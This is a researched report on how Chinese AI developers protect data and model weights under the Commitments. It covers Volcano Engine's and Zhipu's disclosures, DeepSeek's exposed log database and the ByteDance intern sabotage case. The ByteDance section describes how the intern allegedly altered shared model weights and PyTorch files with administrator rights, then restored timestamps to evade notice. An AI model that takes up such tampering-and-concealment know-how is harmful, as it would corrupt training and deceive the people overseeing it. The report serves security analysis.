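Volcano Engine's attack exercises simulate break-ins by outsiders and by malicious insiders (内鬼, literally "inner ghosts"). Commitment IV does not require such tests. The company says it uses them to find and fix weak points, but it publishes no results. It also rewards outside researchers who report vulnerabilities, which the Commitments don't require either.

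The company also describes controls on its own training data. It cleans data, trains models and evaluates them in separate zones, and employees need approval to move between zones. Its logs record who did what to which data, when and why. For pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, it keeps the logs for six months, which is the legal minimum for network logs. The controls on access to training data go further than Commitment III.

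Volcano Engine says it repaired a serious flaw, CVE-2023-34335, in the small management computers built into its servers. It says it updated the machines already in use and set a minimum firmware version for new ones. An auditor could check this claim against the firmware versions on a sample of servers.

#### The company's own weights

Volcano Engine names leaked weights as a risk that directly reduces a model's value, and lists three causes: attackers extracting the weights, attackers inferring them from the model's behaviour, and accidental publication. It does not list theft by an employee. Elsewhere, the company says that misconduct and mistakes by insiders are common causes of data and privacy problems, but it does not connect them to leaked weights.

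Some of Ark's protections apply to models. The platform encrypts a customer's adapted model in storage and decrypts it only in the sandbox's memory. Volcano Engine also says the design protects model suppliers' models, which should include the Doubao models on Ark. But ByteDance's next, unreleased model is more likely to be in a training cluster, and the white paper describes no specific control on copying that model.

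Suppose the engineer who takes an unreleased model home works at Volcano Engine. If she copied it from a sandbox on Ark, she would have needed approval to enter, and there should be a recording of her session. If she copied it from the training zone where she works every day, the closest rule is the one on crossing between zones. That rule might stop her if moving files to a personal drive counts as crossing between zones, but Volcano Engine does not say whether it does, and the rule may cover only datasets.

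#### Certificates

Volcano Engine lists around twenty certificates and assessments. They include:

- ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used international standard for managing information security;
- SOC 1, 2 and 3 audits, in which accountants examine a service provider's controls;
- level three of China's official cybersecurity grading scheme, for its large-model platform;
- ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly, for which the certification company DNV approved it in February 2025;
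- two certifications from CAICT, one for AI and one for cloud services.

The first three are the most relevant to access. Assessors for such standards normally look at how a company grants and withdraws permissions, so their approval is better evidence than the company's own description. Volcano Engine says its cloud platform and model services hold the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It does not say whether the certificate covers the clusters where ByteDance trains its models, and the white paper does not include the assessors' findings.

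The white paper ends with a disclaimer in which Volcano Engine calls the contents a general introduction, does not guarantee what its products do, and says that the customer's contract takes precedence. A customer who wants maintenance work to be approved and recorded should therefore ask for both in the contract.

### Zhipu's survey answers

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, and neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outsiders therefore have less information about these companies' security, though the lack of a response does not mean that it is weak.

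The survey's four sections cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices. It was not designed to examine computer security, but companies could add information in a text box at the end. OpenAI used the box to describe its security work, including rewards for people who report flaws.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff. The team works on product safety, including preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and building classifiers to detect unsafe content. The center is relevant to Commitment I, under which each company sets up a team for *anquan*. But the survey asked only about technical AI safety research, so Zhipu may well have a separate team that protects its servers.

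Its answers on emergencies are more impressive. Zhipu ticked all five measures on the list:

- It can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year.
- It can quickly restrict what a model does, and has tested this as well.
- It has held a full live drill in the past year.
- It has a written plan with a named commander and a duty roster around the clock.
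- It has 24-hour contacts at government agencies for specific risks.

These answers are more specific than Commitment IV's promise on incident response. But they are ticks beside descriptions that the institute wrote, with no supporting documents, and they concern AI safety incidents. The first two measures would also help little after a theft, because they do not affect a copy on someone else's computer.

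Zhipu also appears to have said that it logs everything employees enter into its models and every response, keeps these logs for at least 30 days, and analyses them for abnormal activity. The attribution is uncertain, but the answer fits the institute's summary, which credits Zhipu with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation".

Such logs could reveal an employee who uses an internal model to plan a cyberattack, but probably not one who copies the model's files, because copying them doesn't require querying the model. The same question included an option closer to access control, which was to let only employees with a legitimate research need use models without safety training, and only for a limited time. The company that gave this answer, probably Zhipu, did not tick that option.

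Outsiders have tested the safety of Zhipu's models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) mentions Zhipu's work with CAICT, the only independent testing among the disclosures discussed here. Such tests can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not that too many employees can copy it.

Zhipu's two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 raised a more urgent question about who had access to them. The safeguards Zhipu described restrict the model's users, not the employees who could reach the files. The outside security partners who helped evaluate the model may have used it through Zhipu's servers, which could have kept the weights in one place. If they received copies instead, Zhipu would have had to rely on their security as well as its own.

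### DeepSeek's published policies

DeepSeek's privacy policy, quoted in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gives an idea of how much data the company has to protect. DeepSeek may collect chat histories, uploaded files, passwords, IP addresses, device identifiers and payment records. People who contact the company may also have to send proof of identity or age. Much of this is operational data, so Commitment III covers it.

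The policy passages on collection tell users what the company holds, not which employees can see it. For training data, DeepSeek gives more detail about its methods. It says that it:

- leaves out sources with sensitive information such as credit card numbers;
- screens the remaining data for personal information, and tests the data before use;
- filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe someone's rights;
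- uses both software and human reviewers to look for bias.

It acknowledges that some personal information may still get through because the datasets are so large. The controls it describes apply to the content of the data. A spam filter might catch a crude attempt at poisoning, but a careful attacker would write examples that look normal. None of these controls limits who inside the company can open or copy the dataset.

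DeepSeek has also published a good deal about how it trains its models. It says, for example, that the base model behind R1 was trained on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Such disclosures leave DeepSeek with fewer training secrets to guard.

### Customers' data and the companies' own models

The table sorts the main disclosures by the kind of evidence they provide and by what the disclosed measures protect. It does not cover Zhipu's and MiniMax's Hong Kong listing documents or the security documents that Alibaba Cloud and Baidu publish, any of which may contain further disclosures.

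| Company | Disclosure | Kind of evidence | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Requirements for personal data, content, models and intellectual property | Policy statement | Customers' data, perhaps its own models |
| China Mobile | Internal guidelines on AI risks | Policy statement | AI systems in general |
| iFlytek | Code audits and penetration tests | Described control | Customers' data and its own models |
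| Tencent | Scanner for AI software | Described control, location unspecified | Infrastructure |
| Volcano Engine | Approval and screen recording for maintenance | Described control | Customers' data |
| Volcano Engine | Keys that customers hold; hardware reports | Described control that customers can partly check | Customers' data and adapted models |
| Volcano Engine | Separate zones and logs for training | Described control | Training data, perhaps its own weights |
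| Volcano Engine | Simulated insiders | Described control, no results | Unspecified |
| Volcano Engine | ISO/IEC 27001, SOC audits, level-three grading | Certification | Cloud platform and model services |
| Zhipu | Emergency plan, drill and rollback | Described control | Users of its models |
| Zhipu (probably) | Logs of employees' use of models | Described control | Against misuse of its models, but not copying |
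| Zhipu | Testing with CAICT | Independent testing of model safety | Users and the public |
| DeepSeek | Filtering of training data | Described control | People whose details are in the data |

Of the controls in the table, only iFlytek's testing of its training platform clearly extends to where a company develops its models. Volcano Engine's separate zones may too. The most detailed controls on employees all concern customers' data.

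Companies have good commercial reasons for this emphasis. A bank choosing a cloud provider wants to know who can read its files, and Volcano Engine wrote its white paper for such customers. Few customers will ask how a developer guards an unreleased model. The law also encourages this emphasis, since its detailed rules on staff access concern personal information.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse. A company should not publish the full details of its defences, but Volcano Engine explained its approval process, gateway and screen recordings without revealing anything that would obviously help a thief. Any signatory could publish a similar paragraph about its unreleased weights, covering how many people can copy them, who has to approve a copy, and how long the company keeps the records.

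## What did DeepSeek's open database reveal?

On 29 January 2025, about five weeks after DeepSeek signed the Commitments, the security company Wiz reported that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and API keys. The exposure almost certainly broke the promise in Commitment III to restrict access to operational data. The case that DeepSeek broke its other security promises is weaker. There is no public evidence that model weights leaked or that anyone besides Wiz accessed the database.

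### What Wiz found

Wiz examined DeepSeek because the R1 model had suddenly made the company famous. Its researchers mapped DeepSeek's public internet addresses and found about 30 subdomains. Most looked harmless, such as the chatbot page, a status page and technical documentation. But two, with names beginning "oauth2callback" and "dev", also accepted connections on ports (numbered entry points to a computer) that ordinary websites do not use. Those ports led to a ClickHouse database that required no password. Wiz says it found the database within minutes.

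ClickHouse is an open-source program for searching very large numbers of records quickly, and companies often use it to store logs. When someone sends a message to a chatbot, several programs handle it in turn, and each may log what it received and did. Engineers search these logs to find out why a service is failing. A log store is useful to both engineers and thieves because it gathers records from many parts of a service in one place.

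The main table in DeepSeek's open database contained chat histories, API keys, directory structures and references to internal interfaces. The table's size is a poor guide to how many people were affected, because one message can produce many log lines and many lines contain no chat.

The keys are credentials, so anyone who reads an unmasked key can use it until the company cancels it. A log may need to record which customer sent a request, but it does not need the key itself, which careful developers mask. According to WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data*, users had logged in to the service with these keys, so a thief could have sent requests in a customer's name and probably at the customer's expense. Wiz also mentions "secret keys" but does not specify whether any of them belonged to DeepSeek's own systems, which would have been more serious.

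Visitors could do more than read. Wiz describes the access as full control over database operations, which would normally include changing and deleting records.

The public exposure made the news, and storing the keys in plain text was a separate weakness. A password would have kept strangers out, but every employee with access to the log store could still have read the chats and copied the keys. DeepSeek has not disclosed how many employees had that access.

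### How far the evidence goes

The press reports all rely on Wiz, so they do not independently confirm its findings. Wiz also had a commercial reason to make the incident look important, since it sells cloud security and its post ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. The basic finding is still solid, because Wiz published the addresses and the structure of the table, DeepSeek is not known to have disputed any of it, and somebody closed the database soon after Wiz sent its warning.

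Wiz did not test the most alarming possibilities it raised. It ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there. It said an attacker might have been able to read passwords and other files on the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured ClickHouse. Its researchers also speculated to WIRED that an intruder could have moved into other DeepSeek systems and run code there. Both concerns are reasonable for a database this exposed.

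Wiz's account does not mention model weights, and a log database is an unlikely place to keep them. If the server's files were readable, nobody outside DeepSeek knows what they included. R1's weights were already public, so exposed weights would have been a loss only if they belonged to an unreleased model.

### When it was open, and who else got in

The known dates are:

- **24 December 2024:** DeepSeek signs the Commitments.
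- **6 January 2025:** date of the earliest log entries.
- **20 January:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **29 January:** Wiz notifies DeepSeek, somebody closes the database, and Wiz publishes its findings.

The date of discovery is less clear. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* dates it to "earlier this month", which could mean a few days or a few weeks before publication. Wiz says it reported the problem immediately, so a gap of a few days at most is more likely.

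Accounts also differ slightly on how quickly the database was closed, though all describe a fast response. WIRED reports that it was locked within half an hour of Wiz's messages. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak said it took under an hour, as Satter reported in *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, and CyberScoop reports "within hours".

The database was open from Wiz's discovery until its closure, but it is not certain when the exposure began. The oldest entry is dated 6 January, which does not settle the question. DeepSeek could have loaded older logs into a database that it exposed only later. It could also have deleted earlier entries, in which case the exposure may have begun before 6 January.

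There is also no evidence either way about whether anyone else accessed the database. Luttwak believed that others had found it because it was so easy to find. Jeremiah Fowler, an independent researcher who specialises in exposed databases, told WIRED that somebody would "definitely" have found it quickly. His opinion is useful because he was not involved in Wiz's research, but it is an estimate based on other databases. DeepSeek might be able to tell from its network records. The database's own records would be less reliable, since an intruder with full control could have altered them.

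Wiz did not know whom to contact at DeepSeek, so it sent its warning to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find or guess. DeepSeek did not reply to Wiz, WIRED, CyberScoop or TechCrunch. TechCrunch's report, *DeepSeek allegedly exposed internal database containing users' chat histories & sensitive data* (Whittaker, 2025), appeared the next day. DeepSeek is not known to have published an explanation since, or to have told users whether it cancelled the exposed keys.

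That same week, however, DeepSeek posted a notice on its website about "large-scale malicious attacks" that were disrupting new registrations. No evidence links the attacks to the database, but the notice shows that DeepSeek could tell the public about a security problem when it wanted to.

### Did DeepSeek break the Commitments?

| Promise | What the incident shows | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised access to operational data (III) | The database had no login | Broken |
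| Encrypt operational data (III) | Visitors could read chats in plain text | Not proved |
| Monitor deployed systems (IV) | Wiz apparently noticed the fault before DeepSeek did | Probably fell short |
| Run regular penetration tests (IV) | A simple outside scan found the fault | Not proved |
| Prepare for incidents (IV) | DeepSeek closed the database fast but explained nothing | Partly kept |

The access promise is the clearest case because it does not depend on whether a criminal ever found the database. Chats are operational data, and Wiz read some of them without permission from DeepSeek or its users. The database had no controls, so DeepSeek can't argue that somebody bypassed them.

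It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek kept its promise on encryption. The Chinese clause promises encrypted storage. Whittaker's report describes the logs as unencrypted, which they were for anyone who connected, but a database on an encrypted disk also decrypts its records for anyone allowed to query it, and here that was everyone. DeepSeek could therefore have technically kept the promise while exposing every chat, though there is no evidence that it had encrypted the disk.

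The limits of Commitment IV are a weaker defense for DeepSeek than they might be in other cases. The monitoring promise covers AI systems in deployment. The logs contained real users' chats, so the database was part of the running service, even though one of the two addresses began with "dev", which suggests a development machine. DeepSeek may have had monitoring that failed to flag the open ports, in which case it kept the promise only in form.

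Penetration testing would very probably have caught the fault. Nir Ohfeld, Wiz's head of vulnerability research, told WIRED that exposures like this are usually in a neglected service and take hours to find, whereas this one was "at the front door". William Wright, who runs a security consultancy in Scotland, called it a "rookie mistake" in Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a 'rookie' cyber error* and said such cases are why organisations must assess their own networks. But the Commitments don't say how often to test, so DeepSeek could have tested its systems in December, accidentally exposed the database in January and planned its next test for the spring.

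DeepSeek's half-hour response was impressive for a company that received its warning through guessed email addresses. It suggests that someone with the authority to act read and understood the message. The incident-response clause also calls for improvements afterwards, and DeepSeek has said nothing publicly about those. Its silence broke none of the Commitments, because it had not promised to inform users.

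### A small company in an extraordinary week

DeepSeek's lapse is partly excusable. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* describes a one-year-old firm that reportedly had no public relations staff. Millions of people had just begun using its chatbot, which had reached the top of Apple's and Google's app stores, and attackers were disrupting its service. Security teams at much larger companies make mistakes under less pressure. Ohfeld himself said that databases left open on the internet are an old problem that isn't limited to AI companies.

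The Commitments leave some room for this defence. Companies set their own risk baselines, so a start-up does not need a security department like Huawei's. The text also has no deadline, and CAICT gave companies until mid-March to report on their implementation, so DeepSeek could argue that it was still preparing in January.

I would accept that argument for a programme of penetration tests, which takes months to set up.

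That argument is much weaker for a password, which takes minutes to set and which Chinese data rules had effectively required since 1 January. Sudden fame may not explain the fault either. The oldest entries date from two weeks before R1 came out, so if the database was already open then, DeepSeek made the mistake before its surge in users.

### What regulators found afterwards

Regulators in Italy and South Korea examined DeepSeek's handling of data within weeks, but neither published an investigation of the open database.

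Italy's data protection authority acted on 30 January, the day after Wiz's report. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order lists a breach of Article 32 of the EU's data protection regulation, which deals with security, on the grounds that DeepSeek stored the data in China. It does not mention the database or assess who could log in to DeepSeek's systems, so it is not a ruling on the leak. The authority issued it as an urgent measure before it had finished investigating. DeepSeek had replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that the regulation did not apply to it.

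The South Korean findings of April 2025 are more informative about access. The Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent, according to RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One recipient, Volcano Engine, also received the text of users' prompts. The commission estimated that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users. That figure appears to be 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count the same person up to 30 times, so the real number may be much lower.

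DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the product. The commission replied that this did not require sending the prompts. DeepSeek then blocked the transfers. RFA gives the date as 10 April, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives it as 10 March.

DeepSeek was passing its users' chats to Volcano Engine, which had also signed the Commitments. Whether this broke Commitment III is unclear because the text does not specify who authorises access. DeepSeek neither asked users nor mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy, so it broke its promise if users must authorise access, but not if the company can authorise a supplier itself. There is no evidence that Volcano Engine's staff read the prompts.

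The commission was milder about security in general, recommending that DeepSeek improve the safeguards on all its systems for personal data. It classed this as an "improvement" recommendation, which Asia Business Daily says the commission uses when a legal violation is unclear. It also found that DeepSeek's privacy policy left out the description of security measures that Korean law requires.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had addressed several cybersecurity vulnerabilities that foreign media had criticised. The article does not name the vulnerabilities, but they may include the open database. It is still the closest thing to an official account of what DeepSeek repaired.

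DeepSeek accepted part of the recommendations and resumed downloads in South Korea at the end of April, Asia Business Daily reported. The commission was still dissatisfied in September 2026, this time because DeepSeek had answered Korean users' privacy enquiries in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신* (2026).

### Shared chats in Google, July 2026

DeepSeek chats turned up in public again in July 2026, this time in Google's search results. David Konitzny, a search engine specialist, found them by searching for the web address DeepSeek uses for shared conversations. SecurityLab's *Треть всех пострадавших живут в России* (2026) reports that the chats included work documents, accounting material and conversations about relationships.

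This was a different kind of failure, because users had created each of these pages themselves with DeepSeek's "share" button. CNews' *Переписки пользователей с DeepSeek попали в открытый доступ* (2026) attributes the exposure to an error in access settings, but SecurityLab's explanation, that the pages were public by design and Google indexed them, is more convincing. Private chats were not exposed. According to Лазовский's *Ваши переписки из DeepSeek могли попасть в открытый доступ*, outsiders could see the names of some attached documents but could not download the files.

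DeepSeek warned users that anyone with the link could read the chat, but not that a search engine might list the page. Many people send such a link to one colleague and assume that nobody else will find it. Under Commitment III, DeepSeek can fairly say that the users authorised access. A critic can answer that they authorised only the people they sent the link to, and that websites have standard ways of asking search engines to leave a page out.

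Other companies have made the same mistake. *Claude слил переписки с пользователями следом за DeepSeek* (Jin, 2026) reports that Claude conversations appeared in Google about a week later and that Anthropic blamed the users. ChatGPT had the problem first, in July 2025, and OpenAI soon removed the option that let search engines find shared chats. DeepSeek therefore had a year's warning about this risk.

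## What do other incidents show about internal access?

Two further cases, at ByteDance and Baidu, give some idea of what employees there can access. ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for sabotaging colleagues' model training. Former colleagues allege that he altered shared files and used administrator rights over about four months, while he admits to about five interventions in ten days. Baidu stated in March 2025 that it bars all employees and executives from user data, but press reports of the statement mention no externally verifiable evidence. There is no sign that model weights leaked in either case.

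### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, was an intern at ByteDance from 2021 until August 2024, according to 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). His is the clearest insider case at any company connected with the Commitments, and both sides have described it in some detail. It can't be evidence that anyone broke the Commitments, because ByteDance dismissed him four months before the first companies signed. The signatory is also ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, and he worked in the department for commercial products and technology.

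ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern, after a message in several WeChat groups claimed he had sabotaged the training of a large model. The company said he had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks (Fortune, 2024), but it disputed much of the message. According to Wu (2024), ByteDance said that he had not worked with its AI Lab, that its online services were not affected, and that the message exaggerated in claiming that more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) were affected. It also rejected the claim that it had lost tens of millions of dollars. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that, according to the company, only one research project was affected.

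The dispute resumed two years later. Tian had raised nearly $30 million for an AI start-up, and in October 2026 he gave his version of events on a podcast. Former colleagues responded with a long document.

| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About ten days |
| Target | One research project | An image generator (LlamaGen) and a video generator (Goku) | One other intern's training jobs |
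| Method | Wrote and altered code | Altered shared model weights and software, using administrator rights | Ran a program, written with GPT, that stopped or froze the jobs |

The colleagues' document deserves some weight. Three people signed it, and 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of them were joint first authors on Goku. A ByteDance employee gave a similar account on social media. But Tian is accused of damaging the colleagues' work, and neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new details by mid-October.

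### What could he reach?

Training runs for LlamaGen began failing in March 2024, according to the colleagues' account in 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026). They kept failing until the project's author downloaded a fresh copy of T5, a published language model the project relied on. The team later found that someone had altered the weights of the copy in a shared directory.

ByteDance launched Goku in April and moved computing power to it. Goku's training then started to fail as well. The loss, which measures a model's errors, would jump, or a run would stop for no visible reason. The same code might work one day and fail the next. Researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause.

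The colleagues say Tian's scripts used sudo, a command that runs a program with administrator rights, to replace files in PyTorch, the software used for the training. The scripts then restored each file's original permissions and modification time so that a quick look would show nothing unusual.

This kind of sabotage is hard to diagnose because large training runs often fail without it. When a few machines out of many malfunction, the cause could be a faulty chip, bad data, a wrong setting or an error in the code. To rule out each one, the team has to set up another run and wait for the result.

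If the colleagues are right, ByteDance had two basic weaknesses in access control:

- An intern could change a model file that other projects depended on. The company could have made the directory read-only for most users. It could also have compared the file's checksum with that of the public original, which would have exposed the change at once.
- An intern could act as administrator on machines that other people used for training. Under least privilege, he would have had such rights only where his own work required them.

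The Chinese outlet Jiemian, which Wu cites, had earlier given a different account. It reported that the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform where developers download models and code, to insert destructive code into the team's shared models. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies. ByteDance could fix a software flaw with an update, whereas excessive permissions would remain until somebody reviewed them.

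Tian also describes loose controls in his defence. He says he acted because a newly arrived intern kept shutting down other people's training programs and the team's leader did nothing. By his account, at least two interns could stop colleagues' jobs without permission. This is the most reliable finding about access in the case because it does not depend on whose version of the sabotage is correct.

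Restricting interns as a group would not have been practical. LlamaGen was an intern-led project, according to the colleagues' document, and several of the people who worked on these models had been ByteDance interns. Tian had been at the company for about three years. Companies that rely on interns for research need to set permissions by task, because a job title is a poor guide to what access a person needs.

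### How the team found him

The colleagues say they found the sabotage by chance. On 30 July 2024, while looking into another failed run, they noticed changes to PyTorch's DataLoader, the component that feeds training examples to a model. The changes did not look like normal development work. The team checked who had logged in to the machine and found only its owner and Tian. The next day they found a large amount of code in Tian's personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training.

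ByteDance therefore had login records, which were useful once someone checked them. An automatic alert when one researcher logged in to another's machine might have led the team to Tian months earlier, but it would also have produced false alarms because the group shared equipment. The colleagues also say he took part in meetings about the unexplained failures. If so, he could have learned which explanations the team was considering.

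Tian says in DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”：以暴制暴* (2026) that he lost his access soon after ByteDance identified him and could no longer open even Feishu, the company's workplace app. Withdrawing access is one of the personnel controls that the Commitments leave out, and here it seems to have worked.

The case is weaker evidence about whether ByteDance would have noticed a theft, because failed training runs gave the team a reason to search. An engineer who used the same machines to take an unreleased model home would have caused no failures for her colleagues to investigate. Nobody has accused Tian of copying weights. But administrator rights normally let a user read files as well as change them, so someone with the access his colleagues describe could probably have copied any model stored on those machines.

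### The lawsuit

ByteDance first left the matter to Tian's university. Company insiders quoted by 申妈的朋友圈 say ByteDance went to court because he repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. Tian says he has never denied what he did.

On 5 November 2024, ByteDance described the case in a notice to staff. It also informed two industry alliances against fraud and misconduct, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training Sabotage*. A Beijing court accepted the lawsuit on 25 November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

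The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the company's 8 million yuan tort (wrongful damage) claim and did not order an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Accounts differ on how much Tian must pay in total. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that he also forfeited all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus part of ByteDance's legal costs, which suggests that the sum includes the forfeited wages. Press reports of the ruling do not say whose account of the sabotage the court believed.

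In another case, which IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes as Beijing's first criminal case over the sabotage of AI models, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. He also has to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half of ByteDance's award. Wang worked in a department that makes short dramas with AI. The report does not name the company, so the case may not involve a signatory.

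Employees who know of Wang's sentence have a strong reason not to tamper with a model. But a court can only punish sabotage after it happens, and a company can't count on recovering its losses from an intern. ByteDance has so far been awarded a small fraction of the loss it claimed.

### Would the Commitments have covered it?

Under Commitment III, signatories promise to detect poisoned training data. Chinese media call the affair "model poisoning" (模型投毒), but Tian's colleagues accuse him of altering software and a downloaded model, which are not training data. The promise to control access concerns operational data, and the reports do not mention user chats or uploaded files.

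The monitoring promise in Commitment IV does not clearly apply either, because the team used these machines for research.

That leaves Commitment I's general promise on risk management. If it had applied, a critic could have argued that the team ignored an obvious risk by letting interns interfere with one another's work, and ByteDance could have pointed to its own risk baseline.

The regular code audits in China's 2025 standard on generative AI address the problem more directly. An audit that compared the installed PyTorch files with the official release would probably have found the changes, but the standard came into force more than a year after the sabotage.

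ByteDance's practice may have improved since. Volcano Engine's 2025 white paper describes separate training zones and exercises with simulated insiders, both of which address this kind of risk. There is no public evidence that the intern's case prompted these measures or that they apply to the department where he worked.

### Baidu and the executive's daughter

In March 2025 social media users accused the 13-year-old daughter of a Baidu vice president of helping to publish strangers' personal details. These included real names, identity card numbers, phone numbers and IP addresses, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu Exec Tries to Diffuse Doxxing Controversy*. Her father worked in Baidu's cloud division, so many people suspected she had obtained the data through him. He apologised for her behaviour and said she had found the information on overseas social networking sites.

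Baidu had signed the Commitments three months earlier. If a vice president could look up strangers' details and pass them to his family, the company would have had trouble claiming that it restricted access to operational data. It denied this in several ways:

- An internal investigation found no connection between the leak and either the executive or the company.
- The data came from "doxing databases" on foreign platforms, which collect stolen personal information.
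- Baidu prohibits employees and executives at every level from accessing user data.
- It anonymises data and has strict access controls.

The first of these relies entirely on Baidu. The company's security chief announced the result the day after the executive's apology. That speed isn't suspicious, because a company with good logs could check one person's activity in a few hours. An outside auditor could have examined the same logs, but the press reports do not mention one. Baidu also went to the police, but Mo and Goh (2025) report in *China's Baidu denies data breach after executive's daughter leaks personal info* that its complaint was about false information on the case, including a claim that the girl had admitted getting database access from her father. A police inquiry into rumours would not necessarily test who could open Baidu's databases.

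In principle, outsiders could check the second claim more easily, by searching the foreign databases for the details that the girl published. A match would show only that she could have found them there, and the original source would still be unknown, since the databases combine stolen data from many sources.

Baidu's explanation is nevertheless plausible, and no public evidence contradicts it. The girl was accused of joining an online attack on a woman who had criticised a K-pop singer's work schedule. Sixth Tone notes that organised fan groups have been behind many such cases, and presumably most of their members have no relative at Baidu.

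The statement about staff access is harder to accept literally. In *Baidu stresses strong data privacy measures after executive's daughter doxes netizen*, Chen reports the claim that no executive or employee "is authorised" to access private user data. A company can forbid access without making it technically impossible. Baidu staff presumably also have to repair databases, restore lost files and answer lawful requests from the authorities, and anonymised data would be enough for only some of this work.

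Baidu's claims, as reported in the press, probably mean that staff have no standing permission to browse users' data and that exceptions need some form of approval, as Volcano Engine says they do on its own platform. The reported claims mention two types of control but don't explain how either works, so they count as a policy statement.

As a policy, though, Baidu's rule is stricter than Commitment III, because a manager could not authorise a whole engineering team to read users' files. The rule also treats vice presidents the same as junior employees. This is sensible because senior managers rarely need to see individual users' data, and their accounts would be especially useful to an attacker.

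Baidu had a strong commercial reason to reassure people, because it sells cloud storage and its shares fell by more than 4% in Hong Kong the morning after its statement. It promised a fund to fight cybercrime and an alliance against doxxing (publishing people's private details online). Both target people who steal or spread personal data elsewhere, so customers still would not know which Baidu employees can open their files.

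### Why these cases cannot rank the companies

| Case | Asset at risk | Insider involved? | Who noticed | Relevant pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training runs, software and a shared copy of a public model | Yes; he admits interfering but disputes the extent | His teammates | I, had it applied |
| Baidu, 2025 | Personal data, which Baidu says did not come from its systems | Alleged; Baidu denies it | Social media users | III |
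| Unnamed company, Beijing (court case reported in 2026) | An AI model | Yes, according to the court | Not reported | Unknown |

These cases are not evidence that ByteDance or Baidu has weaker controls than the other signatories, because each became public for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the company's security. ByteDance had dismissed its intern about two months before the WeChat message appeared but had not announced it. Most of the detail about his access emerged only in 2026, when he became a well-funded founder and told his story. Baidu's case drew press coverage because it involved a senior executive's child and a quarrel among pop fans. Outside researchers at Wiz found DeepSeek's open database because the company's sudden fame had led them to look.

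Good security can also make a company look worse. ByteDance could identify its intern partly because it had kept login records, and its lawsuit created a public record. A company without login records might never learn that an employee had altered or copied a model, and one that settled privately would leave no public record. Large companies will also have more incidents than small ones because they employ more people.

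Thefts of unreleased weights are probably the most under-reported type of incident, because the company may not notice, the thief has good reason to keep quiet, and no user loses data or service.
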